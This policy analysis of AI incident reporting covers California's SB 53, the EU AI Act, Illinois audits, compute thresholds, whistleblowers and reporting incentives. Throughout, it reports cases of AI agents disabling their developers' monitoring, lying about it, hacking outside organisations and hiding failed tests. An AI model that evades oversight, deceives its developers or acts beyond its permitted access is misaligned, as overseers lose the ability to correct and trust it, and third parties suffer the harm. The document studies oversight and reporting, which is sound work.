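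A developer may be able to tell from its logs that an agent visited an outside website, but not whether the agent was allowed to be there or what the website's owner lost as a result. The developer and the owner each hold part of the best evidence, and the Australian case suggests that months can pass before they compare what they know.

The delay is a separate issue from whether there was a legal breach. If OpenAI had discovered the intrusion only in September, while searching old records, and told Australia within days, it would have been slow to detect the intrusion but prompt to report it. If it had known since June, the delay would look far worse. An authority can't tell these cases apart unless companies must report both the date of the incident and the date they discovered it. California's form requires only the date of the incident.

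### OpenAI's 19 cases

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June. In mid-September, OpenAI had announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from instructions or goals) and published further cases with it.

The public has learned far more from these disclosures than from any legal filing. They came after the press and outside researchers had exposed incidents that OpenAI hadn't made public, so outside pressure probably played a large part in prompting them. Agencies in California and Britain also disclosed more after critical press coverage.

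No law requires a developer to report every time an agent disobeys, and many of the 19 cases may have been harmless, so they don't amount to 19 missing reports. Although no filing has been published, OpenAI could have reported some of the cases confidentially or mentioned them in its quarterly summaries to California.

The number is also a poor measure of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because it includes only incidents that the company noticed, investigated and chose to publish. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". He may have used a broader definition than OpenAI did, so the gap between 19 and 80 doesn't show that the company concealed cases.

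A developer that looks harder for problems will also find more of them, as Tesla did with crashes. If other AI developers publish fewer cases than OpenAI, their agents may behave better, or the developers may know less about what their agents are doing.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Boone's report for the Associated Press, he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls its conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

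The reported allegations are about safeguards and deceptive promises, and aren't known to include a failure to file an incident report under SB 53. Bonta may think the law didn't require a report, OpenAI may have filed one, or Bonta may have preferred claims with stronger remedies. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Nothing public connects the investigation to a confidential filing, but Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's published disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring. It also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

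OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its technical and independent reports and its new disclosure framework. The objection is partly self-serving, since other developers' problems don't excuse OpenAI's, but it has some merit. If a prosecutor quotes a company's published failures in court, the company's competitors have a reason to publish less. Employers in New York City face a similar choice about whether to publish bias audits that could help someone sue them.

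To reduce this risk, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may reassure a developer's lawyers about filing, but authorities can still investigate the facts in the report, and they should be able to.

### Brussels asks for more

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a report by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

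The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It still had to ask this in October, so either the earlier disclosures hadn't covered the point or the AI Office didn't trust the answer. The requests are useful because the AI Office can choose the questions, whereas a developer chooses much of what goes into an incident report.

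On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. No investigation has found that either company broke a reporting rule.

### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

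The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some legal experts argue that the two companies' incidents fall outside the law because they happened during tests. This reading appeals to developers because, without an exemption, a researcher might face the same paperwork for an experiment as for a product used by millions of people.

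It also means that a developer that lost control of a model after releasing it would have to report any serious harm, but might not have to if it lost control of the same model a month before release, even if the victim's losses were identical. The unreleased model might even be more dangerous, because the developer may not have finished its safeguards.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. Including development in that duty would be odd if everything a developer does before release were exempt.

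The exemption itself also excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached other companies' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that real-world testing means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that they had intended to keep their agents inside. Their reading is probably the better one, so the Commission has a stronger case under the duty to assess risks from development.

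It also matters whether each model had been released. A company that had already released one of the models involved would struggle to claim an exemption that ends when a model goes on the market. For unreleased models, the dispute is open, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as a test of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing. If the decision is that it doesn't, the AI Office would depend on voluntary reports of accidents involving the newest models.

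## What would make frontier-model reports catch more?

California said OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face because the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, also wants it strengthened. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing.

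The most useful changes would let someone other than the developer notice a missing report. Gaps in the law's coverage are easier to fix, but a broader law would still depend on developers to report on themselves.

### Which models should count?

California, New York and Illinois all regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much. Training compute is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But developers keep getting better results from the same amount of compute.

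Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on X in December that the company used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays his clarification that the figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Counting those stages therefore doesn't bring the models within the American laws.

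The laws already count most of this work. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If it spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model and another 3 × 10^25 improving it, the improved version is a frontier model. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because it must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

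The laws may differ on whether to count the compute used to generate training data with another model. A recital of the AI Act includes it, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate examples with a large model and 7 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on them, the smaller model exceeds California's threshold only if the operations used to generate the examples count.

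The threshold determines who has to report an incident:

| Training compute | The three state laws | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | No duty to report | No duty, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk |
| 8 × 10^25 | No duty to report | Duty to report serious incidents |
| 2 × 10^26 | Duty to report critical safety incidents | Duty to report serious incidents |

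Suppose that agents running on the middle model disable their developer's monitoring and lie about it. The developer doesn't have to tell California, even if it also has a larger model that the law covers, because the duty applies to incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". SB 53 only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models, and strictly speaking a smaller model can't have one, because all four categories of incident depend on a frontier model. European law covers the middle model, but the developer may not have to report the episode if it caused no serious harm.

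California could lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, but it would probably have to keep lowering it. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0 and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third. If he is right, a competitor could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, which is California's current threshold, and any further saving would exempt its model from the law. A lower threshold would also cover smaller companies that are far from the frontier. The EU reduces that problem by letting a developer argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

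A threshold based on capability would follow the danger more closely. But a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and could avoid the reporting duty by choosing easy tests. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text, is harder to manipulate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set common limits on progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agrees that it helps forecast a model's strength, but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A model could become much better at hacking without any change in its pretraining loss.

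Revenue is the easiest test for an outsider to check. SB 53 defines "large" frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test alone would miss a laboratory with billions from investors and no product.

The best option is to regulate the developer as a whole. An earlier version of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, did this for incidents. Once a company had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have had to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, the general-purpose models on which it builds its products. Legislators could restore that wording. It would create little extra paperwork for small models, because a developer would have to report on one only if something serious happened. A company that kept every model below the threshold would still be exempt,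 so the state would also need a way to designate developers, as the Commission can designate models.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not extend it to poorly resourced companies or those well behind the frontier. That limit seems sensible, and regulations could be updated faster than laws as the technology changes.

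### Which incidents should count?

The July 2025 version also defined incidents much more broadly. Developers would have had to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. They would also have had to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, without first deciding whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Under that wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it didn't have to report agents that disabled their monitoring.

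This would produce many more reports, most of them of little interest. An agent that hides a failed test from its developer to finish a coding task might technically qualify. Cal OES could handle the volume as the road-safety agency does, by requiring a full report of serious cases within days and a monthly table of minor ones. The table would need only a few fields, including the date of the incident, the date the developer discovered it, the controls involved and whether the agent reached an outside computer.

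Officials would still have to pick out the important cases. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes how to sort incident information as one of the choices that will shape how the law works for years. It also argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Models that only the developer uses

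Large frontier developers normally send Cal OES internal-use summaries every quarter, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain, so a developer need not list its unreleased models or describe what its agents can access. It must publish a report only when it deploys a model, and letting an outside evaluator use the model doesn't count as deployment.

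In December 2026 the public learned that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. 机器之心 notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The models appeared in charts that Kaplan published voluntarily, in response to similar charts from OpenAI. The law didn't require Anthropic to report anything about the models unless it had used more than 10^26 operations on them. Above that threshold, Cal OES should have received a summary of any assessment Anthropic had made of the risks of using them internally.

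The EU can require developers to notify the Commission of a model before releasing it, but a notification shows only that the model exists or soon will. Because the research exemption is disputed, it is unclear whether developers must report an accident during testing.

A better rule would require developers to file a short confidential entry when they first let an unreleased model act as an agent on their own systems. The entry would give the start date, a range for training compute, the systems the model can access and the share of its actions that a monitor checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar measurements, including how well a company oversees its agents.

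Incident counts would be easier to interpret if developers also reported the share of their agents' actions that they monitor. Suppose one developer monitors all of its agents' actions and finds five incidents, while another monitors a fifth of them and finds one. If incidents are as common among the unmonitored actions as among the monitored ones, the second developer also had about five.

Developers could object that these entries would give a spy a list of unreleased models worth stealing. That risk is serious, and is a reason to ask for ranges and leave out technical details. SB 53 already lets only officials who need the internal-use summaries see them. Developers also keep training the same model, so they could argue for months about whether the latest version is new. The rule should therefore also require an update whenever a developer gives its agents access to more systems.

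### What compute suppliers know

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Regulators could use this to check a developer's claims about training compute:

operations = number of chips × seconds × operations per second that each chip achieves

If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a developer needs roughly 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which is equivalent to running 25,000 chips for about 116 days. A customer that rented 20 million chip-hours could not have trained a model above the threshold on those chips at that speed.

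Renting many chip-hours doesn't necessarily mean training a large model. A customer that rented 300 million chip-hours may have trained one enormous model or several small ones, or used most of the chips to answer its own customers' questions. The number of operations per chip-hour is also uncertain, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nesov puts the usual speedup at about 2 times on older chips and 4.4 times on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The state laws count operations regardless of precision, so a supplier that knows only the chip-hours could misjudge the count by a large factor.

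Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every use of their chips, including who ran it and on which model, and let auditors check the logs. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think that further safeguards could bring the error as low as about 6%.

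Suppliers' bills would be a useful check on such a log. Suppose the bills total 100 million chip-hours but the log accounts for only 88 million. An auditor could then ask how the other 12 million were used. At the speed above, they are enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which could produce a model above the EU's threshold.

Records of this kind are better for finding undeclared models than for finding incidents, since an agent can attack another company with very little compute. They are also much weaker evidence when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer is then its own supplier. The problem is less serious when a developer rents from several suppliers. Each supplier then has records of only part of the developer's compute, but regulators could solve this by combining the bills, as Europe's financial supervisors combine banks' technology contracts.

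### Employees and victims

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a developer decided not to report something. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

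California's AI law limits its whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The July 2025 version of the bill covered employees generally, as well as contractors.

The employees who see an incident first may have the weakest whistleblower protection. An engineer who maintains a company's computers might notice that agents have switched off their monitoring. Because she isn't on the risk team, she must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. If the company has no legal duty to report the episode, there may be no violation for her to report. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the risk team who reported the same episode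 as a danger.

The whistleblower provisions cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. An employee who works on risk is therefore protected when warning the state about a dangerous model, even if the employer doesn't have to report on it. Extending this protection to every employee and contractor would cost the state little. The warnings go to authorities and are exempt from the public records law, which should ease companies' worries about leaked secrets.

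The attorney general will receive employees' reports and Cal OES will receive developers' reports, so the state could compare the two. Suppose developers report six incidents, employees report four, and two appear on both lists. The two-list method would estimate 12 incidents in total (6 × 4 / 2). With numbers this small, one more match would cut the estimate to eight. Employees may also stay quiet about incidents their company has already reported, which would make the estimate too high. Still, one incident that only an employee reported would be a good reason to question the developer.

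Victims may not know who attacked them. By law, the form Cal OES offers the public must include questions about why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model. The owner of a hacked website can't know how much compute went into training the attacker's model, or whether the model had deceived its developer.

Victims need a simpler form for submitting times, network addresses and copies of suspicious messages. Cal OES could send these details to the registered developers, which would have a few days to search their logs and answer. Most complaints would probably involve ordinary criminals, and developers would resent the searches. The office could limit the searches by accepting only reports with technical evidence. Police and bystanders already help collect and report evidence after car crashes, but victims of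 frontier models have no similar help unless the state creates it.

### Inspectors and outside auditors

An inspector can look for incidents that a developer has misclassified or failed to notice. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

Inspectors could find unreported incidents by checking a random sample of days instead of reading every log. If a developer failed to report incidents on 20 days of the year, inspectors who read the complete logs for 10 random days would have a 43% chance of including at least one day with an unreported incident. With 30 days, the chance rises to 83%. These figures assume that the logs are intact and that inspectors recognise every incident they see. If agents can disable their own monitoring, inspectors also need records that the agents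 can't alter.

Illinois will rely on outside auditors instead of state inspectors. Its SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement takes effect for large frontier developers on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so mandatory audits can attract support from both parties.

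The auditor must judge every year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and other materials they reasonably need, though the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

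Illinois's rules are much stronger than New York City's hiring-audit rules, but the developer redacts both the copy of the audit it publishes and the copy it sends the state, so officials can't easily tell whether the redactions are justified. The state should receive the full version in confidence.

The auditors will also have to use the law's narrow definition of an incident, so a developer that correctly decides an alarming episode falls outside it has complied. To make audits more informative, Illinois could require developers to record every episode they considered reporting, with the reason for each decision not to. The auditor would check a sample and publish the totals. By contrast, California's follow-up interviews about government systems were with agencies that had declared something.

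Other audits will start sooner, but no law requires them:

| Arrangement | Status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Required by law | January 2028 at the earliest |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary commitment by six companies | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Evaluators placed inside Anthropic | Voluntary plan by one company | Planned |
| Independent testing at every stage in California | The governor's recommendation | Needs new rules |

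The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. They may have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, but a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored a finding would break its commitment without violating a law like Illinois's.

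Anthropic plans to go further by giving evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators who work inside the company could notice problems that an annual auditor would miss. The main objection is that Anthropic could narrow their access or end the arrangement just when they found something embarrassing. A contract that let them report to Cal OES or the AI Office without the company's permission would make the plan much more credible.

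Finding suitable auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers often lack auditing experience. Experts also move between government and AI developers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. California has passed laws to set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them. Those laws may increase the supply, but an auditor that depends on a few rich clients will always have a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditor and charging the developer for the audit.

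### Making a report cheaper than silence

A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if

R < p × (D + F)

R is the cost of reporting, including lawyers, questions from officials and lawsuits that quote the report, and p is the chance that the incident comes out even if the company doesn't report it. D is what the company would then lose through lawsuits and bad publicity, and F is the fine for failing to report.

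Suppose that D is $20 million. The fine needed to make reporting the cheaper choice depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Cost of reporting | Chance that the incident comes out anyway | Reporting is cheaper if the fine exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | $180 million |
| $20 million | 50% | $20 million |
| $5 million | 10% | $30 million |
| $5 million | 50% | No fine needed |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change the decision in any of these cases. Illinois allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales, which is enough to change the decision in every case. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue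 faces no fine for failing to report.

This calculation simplifies how companies decide, and many employees would want to report a dangerous incident whatever the consequences. But it shows why punishing a company for what it reports can backfire. Every lawsuit based on a voluntary disclosure raises R for the next company. A large fine for failing to report can offset this, but it also gives developers a reason to look less carefully for incidents, because California's deadline starts only when they discover one. Fines should therefore come with a duty to monitor agents and keep the logs.

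Confidential filing is the simplest way to make reporting less risky for developers, and California already has it. But outsiders then can't judge whether the state acted on a report. Cal OES could publish a short account of each serious incident after six months, once the developer has had time to fix the fault, and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

Lawmakers could go further and protect companies that report promptly by barring the use of the report itself as evidence of fault. Victims could still sue if they proved the facts using other evidence. Some will reasonably feel that this makes their case harder. But the state would at least learn that something had happened, and a victim may have no case if nobody knows whose agents were responsible. The protection should lapse if the company leaves out a material fact, as Cruise did about its taxi, or if it caused the harm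 deliberately.

### A register of developers

New York and Illinois will soon have something close to a register of frontier developers. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file an annual statement in Illinois giving their identity, addresses, ownership and contacts. New York requires renewal every two years, and California has no equivalent, according to a Latham & Watkins comparison. These filings list companies but not models, which McKernon and colleagues' proposed register would also include.

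The companies should be easy to list, unlike governments' thousands of algorithms, which are spread across agencies, many of which don't know what they bought. If the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of at most 15 companies still holds, officials could meet each one every quarter, including those that reported nothing, in no more than 60 meetings a year. Compute suppliers could also refuse very large jobs from unregistered developers, much as app stores in China can turn away unfiled apps. However, developers could avoid such a rule by using offshore suppliers or their own data centres.

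Knowing which companies develop frontier models doesn't reveal what happens inside those companies. An exchange has its own record of the orders a trading algorithm places, but usually only the developer has a complete record of what its AI agents do. Access to those records would therefore help regulators more than better reporting forms would.

A register that catches nothing could still be worth having, because officials would learn how the industry works before an emergency. They would know whom to call, which models were running and what a normal filing looks like. European supervisors, for example, used a register of banks' technology contracts to decide which suppliers to oversee. *Trust but Verify* makes a similar argument for SB 53, that policymakers who must act under uncertainty need evidence about AI's risks to write better rules later. Illinois will charge large developers fees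 to cover the cost of administering its law, so taxpayers need not pay for all of the expertise.

The argument against registers and reporting duties is that they can falsely reassure people. Customers may mistake registration for approval, and legislators may put off stronger rules because a reporting law already exists. New York City's technology office cited 100% compliance when its only evidence was agencies' own certifications. A state could mislead people in the same way by announcing zero critical safety incidents among frontier developers, especially if most of those developers' models were below the threshold.

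The risk of false assurance depends largely on what the state publishes. In its first annual summary, Cal OES could state how many developers the law covered, how many reports came from people other than developers, and how many reports it checked against logs. It should publish the last number even if it is zero.
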